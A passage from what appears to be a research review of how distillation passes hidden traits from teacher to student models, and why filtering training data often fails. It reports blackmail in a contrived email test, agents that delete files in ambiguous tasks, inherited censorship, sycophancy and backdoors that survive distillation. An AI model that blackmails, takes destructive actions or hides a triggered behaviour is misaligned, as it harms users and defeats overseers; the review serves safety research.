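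The students in *Imprinting* had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and fewer than 7,000 training examples each. The campaigns against Claude collected millions of exchanges for much larger models, and Dong and colleagues' experiments with numbers suggest that more data could strengthen the effect. But a commercial student also learns from many other sources, which could dilute the effect. When *Imprinting* replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance rose from 31.0 to 47.4 per cent, about the same as with the unaltered teacher alone. Granite needed three-quarters of its training answers to come from the unaltered teacher to recover to the same extent.

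All the students in the main experiment were trained with LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning from numbers disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, and nobody has repeated *Imprinting* that way. The effect in *Imprinting* does seem less sensitive to the system prompt. Nief and colleagues' students usually lost their preference when the system prompt changed, but the difference between *Imprinting*'s students remained on ManagerBench, which puts a new scenario in the system prompt each time.

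The choice of test probably made the effect easier to find. Like ManagerBench's scenarios, several of the 22 sentences used to alter the teachers involve small risks of injury, untraceable harm or common industry practices. The students never saw those sentences, so the transfer is real, but it may not extend to values less closely related to this conflict.

In a second test, the students worked as agents with software tools, one of which was harmful. In scenarios where they used any tool, students of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher chose the harmful one more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. The rates were 31 per cent against 26 for Qwen2.5 and 75 against 68 for Granite. These differences are much smaller than those on ManagerBench. The Granite result also depends on how the researchers count unfinished tasks, and Qwen2.5 had largely stopped using tools after distillation.

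## Why filtering the training data often fails

A developer who knows a teacher's faults can find and delete the training examples that show them. This works well when the fault is a particular phrase. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the teacher received each patient's correct diagnosis and wrote out reasoning that led to it. It sometimes revealed that it had been given the answer by writing "ground truth is" before the name of the disease. A student trained on this reasoning used the same phrase, even though it had not received the diagnosis. When the researchers filtered such phrases out of the training data, the student wrote them in only 3 of 2,000 outputs, and its diagnoses became more accurate.

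Few of the behaviours that matter for safety come with such a phrase. Student models have learned several of these behaviours even after researchers deleted every example they could find.

### Three habits of Gemini

The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind published informal results on three unwanted behaviors that Gemini 3 Flash shows after supervised fine-tuning. The first is blackmail in a highly contrived test, in which the model handles a company's email, finds out about an executive's affair and can threaten to reveal it. The second is date confusion, which the team measures by asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counting how often the model expresses doubt that it is 2026. The third is negative emotion, which the team measures by repeatedly telling the model that it is wrong and having a second model rate the first model's distress from 0 to 10.

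To find out where the habits came from, the team fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the public training set of Olmo 3, a model without these habits. Only the source of the answers changed between runs. One student learned from the answers in Olmo's own training set, which Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 had written. Each of the others learned from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 or Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

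Whether a student showed blackmail and date confusion depended on its teacher. Both persisted in the student of Gemini 3.1 Pro but not in the student trained on Olmo's answers, and the students of Kimi and GLM fitted the same pattern. The base model and the prompts were identical, so the answers must have made the difference. Some students may have been too weak to notice the chance to blackmail, which the team thinks is why Olmo itself doesn't do it. The student trained on Olmo's answers did notice the chance slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it noticed.

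Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Google's fine-tuning prompts to Olmo's, and after that the choice of teacher made little difference. Something in Google's fine-tuning data probably brings it out, perhaps exchanges that the model learns to answer with frustration. The base model matters too, because Gemini showed more distress than Olmo after training on the same Olmo data.

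### Deleting prompts and swapping answers

The team then guessed which prompts might be responsible. For date confusion, it picked the 734 prompts where Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. For blackmail, it picked the 540 where either answer involved role-play. It trained four students for each habit, with the same result both times:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Habit in the student |
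|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present, almost undiminished |

Filtering (last row) had almost no effect on the habit, but using a different teacher's answers to the same 5 to 7 per cent of prompts (third row) removed it.

A simple model makes this less puzzling. Suppose a student decides how to handle a new request by taking a weighted average of its training examples. Let $t_i$ be 1 if Gemini wrote answer $i$ and 0 if it came from Olmo's set, and let $w_i$ measure how closely example $i$ resembles the new request. The chance that the student shows the habit is then

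$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For a request that involves a date, suppose each of the 734 selected prompts has an invented weight of 100 and each of the other 9,266 has an invented weight of 1. If Gemini answers every prompt, $r$ is 100 per cent. If Olmo's answers replace Gemini's on the selected prompts, $r$ falls to 9,266 out of 82,666, or 11 per cent. If the developer deletes those prompts instead, they leave both the numerator and the denominator, and $r$ is 9,266 out of 9,266, still 100 per cent. Deletion adds no evidence against the habit, so the student relies on the next most similar examples, which the same teacher wrote.

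The model also predicts that $r$ should rise in proportion to Gemini's share when the two sets of answers are mixed at random. Date confusion rose smoothly, as predicted. Blackmail was noisier and rose with fewer of Gemini's answers. It increased even when Gemini answered only 89 prompts, less than 1 per cent of the total. These prompts came from a public safety dataset, and one of the two models had refused them. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays whatever role a scenario offers, and that the student learns this readiness from many kinds of answer.

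### The same tests on open models

Arthur Conmy, who worked with Blank and colleagues on the steering-vector explanation of subliminal learning, repeated much of this with publicly available models. Each teacher answered 20,000 prompts from Olmo's training set. The student came from a different model family and was trained with LoRA.

The teacher for blackmail was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails nearly every time in Conmy's version of the test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in 4.7 per cent of attempts before training on Gemma's answers and in an average of 25.8 per cent afterwards, across three runs that ranged from 21 to 31 per cent. But two other students barely changed. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model blackmailed at most 1 per cent of the time, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model at most about 3 per cent. The Llama student was too small to follow the scenario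 and often wrote gibberish. The Qwen student engaged with it, and in one case set the emails about the affair aside as personal. Conmy has no good explanation for the difference, so a developer can't use these results to predict which students are at risk.

Deleting prompts also failed in Nemotron. Conmy removed the 844 prompts that seemed to involve role-play, 4.2 per cent of the total, but the student still blackmailed in 26.2 per cent of attempts. When the assistant version of Qwen3.5-9B answered those prompts instead, the rate fell to 8.7 per cent. This removed about four-fifths of the increase, though the replacement teacher blackmailed only 2 per cent of the time.

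Conmy also trained the Qwen base model on answers from Gemma 3 27B, which is unusually prone to distress. A judge model scored every training example for negative emotion, and Conmy deleted all that scored 1 or more out of 10. The student trained on the rest still had an average distress score of 0.68, well above that of a student taught by a Llama model. When Conmy instead deleted every example flagged in any of several judging passes, the number removed rose from 1,011 to 1,988, but the average fell only to 0.63. These averages are low and come mostly from scores of 1 and 2, although one student trained on filtered data wrote that its mind was "going around the drain".

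Google DeepMind had found that the teacher hardly affected the student's negative emotion, so the two studies' results conflict on this habit. The studies used different teachers and students, and Gemma 3 may have expressed more distress for a student to learn than Google DeepMind's teachers did.

### Censorship without any mention of China

Conmy's most striking result concerns facts that the Chinese government disputes or suppresses. The test had 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs, and a judge model counted how many documented facts each answer actively denied. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44 per cent of these facts. The student, a Llama 3.2 base model with 3 billion parameters, denied about 1 per cent before training.

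Before training the student, Conmy used another model to remove every example that touched on subjects sensitive in China. This removed only 4 of the 20,000 examples, because Olmo's prompts are mostly about other things. After training on the rest, the student still denied about 35 per cent of the facts.

The 1 per cent figure is a weak baseline, because a base model may not answer clearly enough to deny anything. A second comparison avoids this problem. Conmy wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the 20,000. Two students were trained, differing only in which model answered the new prompts, which made up 3 per cent of the total. The student trained with Qwen's answers to the new prompts denied 48 per cent of the facts. The student trained with answers from Gemma 3 27B, a more honest teacher on this subject, denied about 5 per cent.

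The data that carried the censorship may not be entirely unrelated to it. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that answers about politics in general could be responsible. A filter that removes only text about China would miss answers that side with governments elsewhere.

CTGT, an American AI company, got the opposite result. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows*, it used DeepSeek's V4 Flash to train a student for financial work, and the student did not inherit the teacher's censorship. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by the company's chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, describes a test with 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. On the core political pairs,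 the teacher's treatment of the two subjects differed by 45 points out of 100. Every student stayed within 1 point of the OpenAI model it had started from.

The two experiments are compatible. CTGT trained its students only on financial problems, and one of its training sets kept just 181 answers, while Conmy used about 20,000 answers on a wide range of subjects. CTGT's students were also finished assistants that already had settled ways of answering political questions, whereas Conmy started with a base model. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in its result, but it published its prompts and scoring method. Inherited censorship is probably a small risk for a company that distils a Chinese model for a narrow task, but a greater one for a company that uses such a model to turn a base model into a general assistant.

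### Agents that learned to delete files

Filtering should be most likely to work when the unwanted behaviour is a named command. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks where the correct action was to delete an account or file. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe". They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans, which numbered between 64 and 245 depending on the run.

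The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or choose a reversible action like archiving. In one version of the test it wrote a single plan, and in another it worked in a simulated system for up to eight turns and could look things up before acting. Of the two control students, one learned from a teacher fine-tuned on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher fine-tuned on the original 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action.

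| Model | Destructive choice first, single plan | Destructive choice first, several turns | Ended with something destroyed, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

All the teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and their students learned to commit just as quickly. In the single-plan test, this habit alone led to more destructive choices. When the students could investigate first, the control students mostly stopped making destructive choices, but the deleting teacher's student did not. The share of episodes in which it destroyed something was about 23 percentage points higher than for the reversible-action teacher's student.

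The size of the effect is uncertain. In the single-plan test, three runs gave 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent, and an earlier evaluation on only 20 tasks had suggested larger effects. Students almost always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

Dang and colleagues then added an AI auditor to check the surviving plans for any hint of disposing of something. The auditor had caught all five destructive plans in a trial, but it found only one more to remove from the training data. Students trained on the remaining plans averaged 41.8 per cent in the single-plan test. One student went from 8.8 to 27.8 per cent after that single deletion, which suggests that these small experiments are noisy rather than that the auditor did harm.

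The filter may even have helped to pass the habit on. If a teacher plans to delete files whenever a task involves old ones, the filter removes most of those tasks. The student then has fewer examples of handling old files with care, and the missing tasks reflect the teacher's preference even though every remaining plan is harmless. In the three runs, the filter left plans for only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter left most of the data from larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and they still passed on the habit.

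### How a habit survives the filter

The weighted average explains why deletion achieves so little, but not how an answer that mentions no date can teach a student to doubt the date. Google DeepMind considered seven hypotheses, some of which its experiments largely rule out. For example, if pretraining had fixed the habits, Gemini would have shown them no matter which model answered the training prompts. It did not blackmail or doubt the date after training on Olmo's answers, so pretraining could explain at most part of its negative emotion.

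Filtering may also fail because the training examples don't cover some situations. The student may then fall back on what it learned in pretraining, and deleting more examples can't help. This could explain negative emotion, which depended on the prompts, but not blackmail or date confusion, which changed with the teacher while the prompts stayed the same. It doesn't explain the censorship either. Olmo's prompts left a large gap about China, but a Llama model falling back on its own pretraining would be unlikely to adopt Qwen's denials.

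Subliminal learning is a poor explanation for most of these results because it normally requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and in Conmy's pairs the teacher and student came from different companies. The student of Gemini 3.1 Pro also blackmailed more than its teacher, which Google DeepMind takes as evidence that the student did not simply copy the teacher's traits.

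Subliminal learning is still a good candidate explanation for the deleting agents' behaviour, since teacher and student were copies of the same Llama model. In a Qwen student of the same teacher, the rate in the single-plan test rose only from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent. The random-task teacher had caused a larger increase in Llama, so the Qwen result is not good evidence that the habit itself passed from one model family to another.

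#### Mild traces

Filters may miss faint versions of a trait. An answer that sounds slightly discouraged, or slightly deferential to a government, can pass a filter and still shift the student a little, and the effect of thousands of such answers could add up. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough test of filters against such a trait. They told a teacher to admire a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 telltale patterns or that an AI judge found even slightly favourable to the subject. Students from other model families still came to name the subject as their favourite, while students of a neutral teacher almost never did.

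Even filtering by a judge that knew the subject and the method made little difference. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 66 per cent of the time after this filtering, compared with 64 per cent after the researchers deleted a random tenth of its data. Paraphrasing had a larger effect, though Draganov and colleagues also describe it as marginal. It reduced the figure for Catholicism to 44 per cent, and GPT-4.1 mini's choice of Reagan fell from 78 to 24 per cent.

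One proposed explanation is that models from different companies learn similar associations in pretraining, so wording that hints at a subject to one model also hints at it to another. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for such hints, passed on the preference better than prompts with few reasonable answers. As the weighted average would predict, transfer depended on the proportion of altered answers in the data rather than their number.

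Conmy doubts that the filters in this study were good enough. Work by Blank and Bhatia suggests that they let through indirect associations, such as London with rain and with fish and chips. The informed judge did catch one list of things people forget when planning a party, which included the British term "bin liners". If Conmy is right, phantom transfer comes from mild traces that the filters missed and is not a separate phenomenon. It would then be less mysterious but not much easier to stop, because the judge already had far more information than a real developer would.

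Mild traces left in the filtered data explain the results for the deleting agents less well. In the plans that survived filtering, the deleting teacher chose slightly less consequential actions than the reversible-action teacher did, so a student that only copied these visible choices should have become more cautious.

#### An inferred persona

The student may instead infer from the answers as a whole what sort of assistant would write them, and then behave like that assistant in situations the data never covered. There is some evidence that students can identify their teachers. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* asked an Olmo model who it worked for. The model named OpenAI in 7 of 8 attempts after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers, and Anthropic in 7 of 8 after fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's. But answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little such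 effect.

If students do infer a persona, the inference doesn't depend on a name. Conmy deleted every answer that contained a name such as "Google" or "Gemma", and the new student no longer identified as Gemma but showed just as much distress. Google DeepMind's three habits also behaved too differently for a single inference, that the student is Gemini or Gemma and should act on everything it has learned about that model, to control them all.

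*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* supports a looser version of this claim. The researchers fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo model and tried to remove habits such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the training documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling". The researchers ranked the documents by their likely influence on the habit, but deleting the top 10 per cent did not change how often the student used the phrase. Training on coding problems alone also brought out many of a general assistant's habits. However, the model had seen conversations with a general assistant before fine-tuning, so the coding data may have revived old habits rather than taught new ones.

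Mild traces and an inferred persona are hard to separate as explanations, because a student can only infer a persona from traces in the text. Whether a better filter would help depends on which explanation is right. A more sensitive judge could find the examples that carry the habit if they are faint but limited in number. But if nearly every answer adds a little evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, no filter can remove the habit without removing most of the data. In Conmy's repeated filtering for distress, nearly twice as many deletions had little effect, which points towards the second explanation. The follow-up on political answers could still favour the first for censorship.

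### Answering the prompts again

Deleting bad examples can work when the rest of the data comes from a different source. The Olmo researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7 per cent of test questions. When an AI judge picked 6,000 examples to delete, including 97 per cent of the bad advice, the rate fell to zero. Deleting 6,000 examples at random reduced it only to 13.9 per cent. The ordinary conversations were unrelated to the bad advice, so the student did not learn a similar habit from them.

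Refusals were the main exception among the assistant habits in the same study, and filtering did reduce them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar success. An OLMo 2 model had begun to comply with some harmful requests during direct preference optimisation. Goodfire used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to find the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining the model significantly reduced the behaviour. A company that distils a single teacher is usually in a worse position, because the same model wrote both the faulty examples and the rest of the data.

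Such a company can keep the troublesome prompts and have another model answer them. This worked for date confusion and blackmail in Gemini, for blackmail in Nemotron and for censorship in Llama, and each case involved less than a tenth of the data. It doesn't require the first teacher's weights or probabilities, so a customer of a closed model can do it. It also takes little compute. If a second teacher the size of the first rewrote 5 per cent of the 200 billion tokens in the illustrative fine-tuning run, it would need about 2 × 10²¹ operations, a twentieth of what the first teacher used.

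The developer needs a second teacher without the fault, but that teacher will have faults of its own. Conmy used Qwen3.5-9B to correct blackmail and Gemma 3 27B to correct censorship. In the other experiments, Qwen3.5-9B was the source of the censorship and Gemma 3 27B of the distress. No single model was a safe choice for every subject, so a developer who replaces answers on several subjects may need several teachers.

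Developers also need to know which prompts to replace, which they can't know for a fault nobody has thought of. The choice was obvious for date confusion and censorship, but few people would have guessed that role-play prompts were the ones to replace for blackmail. Conmy compares adding good answers on one subject after another to a game of whack-a-mole, because it corrects each known fault without removing whatever carries the others.

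Dang and colleagues therefore recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations instead of relying on inspecting the data. Their own student scored about as well as the original model on general tests and nearly always respected explicit prohibitions, so only tasks that left the decision open revealed what it had learned.

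## Whether students inherit sycophancy

There is little direct evidence on whether sycophancy passes from teacher to student. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Their students' sycophancy depended strongly on the choice of teachers, but each student learned from the contrast between two teachers, whereas a developer who distils a competitor's model usually trains on a single teacher's answers. The evidence is less direct for that kind of distillation and for teachers that only grade the student's answers.

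### Three kinds of test

A model can drop a correct answer when a user objects, side with a user's stated opinion, or excuse a user's bad conduct. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used a published test for each of these forms of sycophancy. In SycEval, the model answers a question in mathematics or medicine, and the user responds with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. In the opinion test, users describe their beliefs and ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model picks the user's position.

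The third test, ELEPHANT, scores the advice that models give. Some of its prompts come from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in these posts the forum had blamed the poster. A judge model records whether the reply validates the poster, avoids direct guidance or accepts the poster's version of events. ELEPHANT also retells some stories from the other person's side, so a model that clears both people of blame has contradicted itself.

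Dropping a correct answer is an error, but agreeing with someone's politics or comforting them may not be. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, meaning that the model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

A model's certainty also affects its score. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's own answer and the one the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the suggestion narrows that gap:

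$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

A model switches to a suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts its preference toward that answer by at least as much as it originally favored its own. Suppose a suggestion shifts both a teacher and its student by 2, but the teacher originally favored its own answer by 4 and the student by 1. If there are two possible answers, only the student switches, although the suggestion influenced both models equally.

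### Sycophancy without a sycophantic teacher

A teacher and student may both be sycophantic because developers trained both on human preferences. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model trained to predict their preferences can learn to score agreement highly. Reinforcement learning then makes agreement more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those that earn high rewards.

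The human preference for agreeable answers may be weak, however. In three datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable of two answers only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was often largest when the user was right.

Sycophancy also appears before preference training. Yang and colleagues tested the base, SFT and final versions of three open models. The table shows their sycophancy scores in per cent.

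| Model | Drops correct answers | Sides with opinions | Gives sycophantic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues found that sycophantic advice rose sharply during SFT, the stage at which a student usually learns from a teacher's answers. Teachers could have caused some of that rise, but the researchers did not vary who wrote the answers, so they can't tell whether teachers contributed.

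Yao and colleagues also found that base models follow suggestions in a prompt, and follow a professor's more than an unreliable person's. But when an objection came without reasons, their base models mostly kept their answers, and only post-trained models readily changed them. The base models in the table abandoned many more of their answers, perhaps because SycEval's rebuttals also include reasons and citations. Either way, two assistants can be equally sycophantic without one having learned it from the other.

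### Learning from the contrast between two teachers

Blank and colleagues started with OLMo 3 7B after SFT. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study answered correctly, then objected with 11 different messages, such as "Are you sure?", that didn't name another answer. The model gave way 12.5 per cent of the time. They then trained copies of it by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers. One teacher wrote all the preferred answers, and another wrote all the rejected ones. The prompts stayed the same, and only the teachers changed. These are six of the 16 pairings:

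| Teacher of preferred answers | Gave way | Teacher of rejected answers | Gave way | Student gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 27.1% | OLMo-2-7B | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.4% | OLMo-2-32B | 27.1% | 17.9% |

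Qwen3-32B was hardly more sycophantic than the student had been, yet the student's rate tripled. The reason is probably that DPO teaches the contrast between the teachers. If teacher $C$ writes every preferred answer and teacher $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the preferences for an answer $y$ is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

Qwen3-32B gave way about 23 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so the contrast between them strongly favours giving way. Across all pairings, the log ratio of the teachers' rates accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates.

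The more sycophantic teacher was usually also the larger one, so this result doesn't prove that the teachers' sycophancy was the cause. The teachers' parameter counts account for about 82 per cent of the variation when they replace sycophancy rates in the same calculation. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, but preferring its answers still nearly doubled the student's sycophancy rate.

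The OLMo 2 teachers provide the best test, because the smaller one was clearly more sycophantic. The student gave way 6 points more often when the smaller teacher's answers were preferred than when the larger one's were. This supports the idea that students inherit sycophancy, but the effect is much smaller than those from the Qwen teachers and comes from a single pair of training runs.

Some of what the students learned may not have been sycophancy. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Qwen3-0.6B gave in 59 per cent of the time, slightly more than Qwen3-32B. Its resistance to bare objections therefore looks more like a tendency to repeat itself than a tendency to keep correct answers. The OLMo 3 student already accepted 97.5 per cent of named wrong answers before DPO, so that version of the test could show almost no increase.

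The choice of teachers mattered for a second student too. Tülu 3 8B gave way 11.4 per cent of the time after SFT and 7.0 per cent after its original DPO training. When Blank and colleagues kept the DPO prompts but had Qwen3-32B write the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the rate was 27.0 per cent.

Inspecting OLMo 3's preference data would have revealed little sycophancy to remove. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples contained a user's factual correction, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving way. A judge model detected agreement with the user in 5.9 per cent of preferred answers and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. Blank and colleagues also tried the probe method that Goodfire had used successfully against harmful compliance, but removing up to 60,000 examples did not reduce sycophancy. Students trained on random samples from the Qwen pair gave way more often as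 the amount of data increased, from 14.3 per cent of the time after 10,000 examples to 31.1 per cent after 75,000.

### Answers from a single teacher

Blank and colleagues also fine-tuned the OLMo 3 student on the preferred answers alone, which Qwen3-32B and a mixture of other models had written. This is ordinary response distillation. The student's sycophancy rate rose from 12.5 to 21.3 per cent, less than half the increase from DPO on the same dataset. They did not train a matching student on answers from less sycophantic teachers, so fine-tuning on any new answers could have caused some of the rise.

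Students may also inherit sycophancy through a teacher's tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give warmer responses. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. In a summary of the work, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warmer models were 40 per cent more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

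Conmy found that a teacher's emotional tone can pass to a student through ordinary answers. A developer who distils a very friendly assistant might therefore produce a student that is also friendly and, as a result, more likely to agree with false claims. This is plausible but unproven, because neither study tested for sycophancy in a student that had inherited its teacher's warmth.

### The teacher as grader

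A teacher can also influence a student by grading it, as Claude apparently did for DeepSeek. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to each prompt and the grader scores them. With $r_i$ as the score of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of the group, the training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

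Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the grader gives 7.1 to the four that agree with the user and 7.0 to the others. The values of $A_i$ are then +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 10 and 0. A slight bias toward agreement in the grader can therefore determine what the student learns when the answers are otherwise equally good.

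Many graders score answers higher when they agree with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five open reward models on questions where they had preferred the correct answer. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 22 to 55 per cent of cases on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that grading instructions can pass on this kind of preference. They searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value and another for its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for sycophancy.

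The researchers trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under each rubric. After 1,000 steps, students whose rubrics emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for those whose rubrics opposed it. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training, but it was small, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment varied the grader's instructions rather than the grader, so it doesn't show that a more sycophantic teacher produces a more sycophantic student.

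Two other studies changed the grader's preferences but kept any mention of them out of the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student model wrote lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, prompted to love a particular animal, picked the lists that this prompt made relatively more likely. Training the student on those choices increased its preference for that animal, and training it on the reversed choices reduced that preference.

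*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar result with GRPO, which trains the student only on its own text and the grader's scores. The student picked up the grader's preference in 17 of 46 usable experiments. Graders that favored harshness or rudeness also changed how one student described itself, but by at most about one percentage point. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the grader came from another model family.

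Neither study tested sycophancy, and both used the grader's probabilities as scores instead of asking for its verdict. If a company has a competitor's model grade its student, an openly stated preference for agreeable answers is probably a greater risk than a hidden one.

### Released students and their teachers

Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly by distillation from larger ones, including Qwen3-32B, so Blank and colleagues' scores allow a rough comparison between students and teacher. When the user objected without naming another answer, Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6 per cent of the time and the three smaller models between 0.6 and 6.7 per cent. When the user named a wrong answer, Qwen3-32B gave way 54 per cent of the time and the smaller models 50 to 59 per cent. The comparison supports no clear conclusion, because the students look much less sycophantic than the teacher in the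 first case and about the same in the second.

DeepSeek's R1 and its distilled students would make another natural comparison, but there seem to be no published scores for both on the same sycophancy test. Such scores would also be hard to interpret. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found reasoning models consistently less sycophantic than ordinary assistants, so a student might become less sycophantic by learning to reason, however sycophantic its teacher was. It is also unclear how a model's ability affects sycophancy. Larger models were often more sycophantic in Blank and colleagues' tests, but *Check My Work?* (2025) found more capable models less likely to accept a learner's wrong suggestion.

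### A control that would show inheritance

The clearest test would train two copies of the same student on answers to the same prompts from two teachers that differ only in sycophancy, as *Imprinting* did for harm avoidance. Researchers could make both teachers from one model, so that neither was larger or better at the task, and keep only correct answers that contained no sycophancy. They could then calculate a transfer ratio, as König and colleagues did for weakened refusals. The student's earlier preference training would affect both copies equally and cancel out in the comparison. The two teachers could also grade the student's own answers under one rubric, to test separately whether sycophancy passes through grading.

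Average rates could still hide what the student learned. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 checkpoints and found that models with similar averages often change their answers under pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions these would be for the final Tülu 3 8B, after allowing for the answers it changed without pressure. Using its behaviour at the preceding training stage removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, compared with only 19 per cent when using the behaviour of another model trained from the same base.

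Researchers could look for the same kind of match between teachers and students. If each student gave way more on the questions where its own teacher is weak than on those where the other teacher is weak, general effects of fine-tuning would not explain the pattern well.

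## Backdoors and suppressed abilities

A teacher's caution or friendliness affects many of its answers, but some behaviours rarely appear in them. A backdoor has no visible effect until a prompt contains its trigger, and a model trained to suppress an ability may never use it. A student can still inherit a backdoor, depending on how much of the teacher's prediction it learns from and which prompts the developer uses.

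### One backdoor and four kinds of training data

Mansurov and colleagues distilled their backdoored Qwen and Gemma teachers into same-sized and smaller students. The teachers either continued lists of numbers or answered ordinary questions from a public dataset, with 3,000 examples of each. The students learned either from the teacher's text or from its probabilities for the 1,000 likeliest tokens. No student saw an example of the backdoor. The table shows how often the students refused when a prompt contained the trigger made of everyday words. The same trigger made the teachers refuse at least 99 per cent of the time.

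| Student | Before distillation | Text of number lists | Probabilities for number lists | Text of ordinary answers | Probabilities for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
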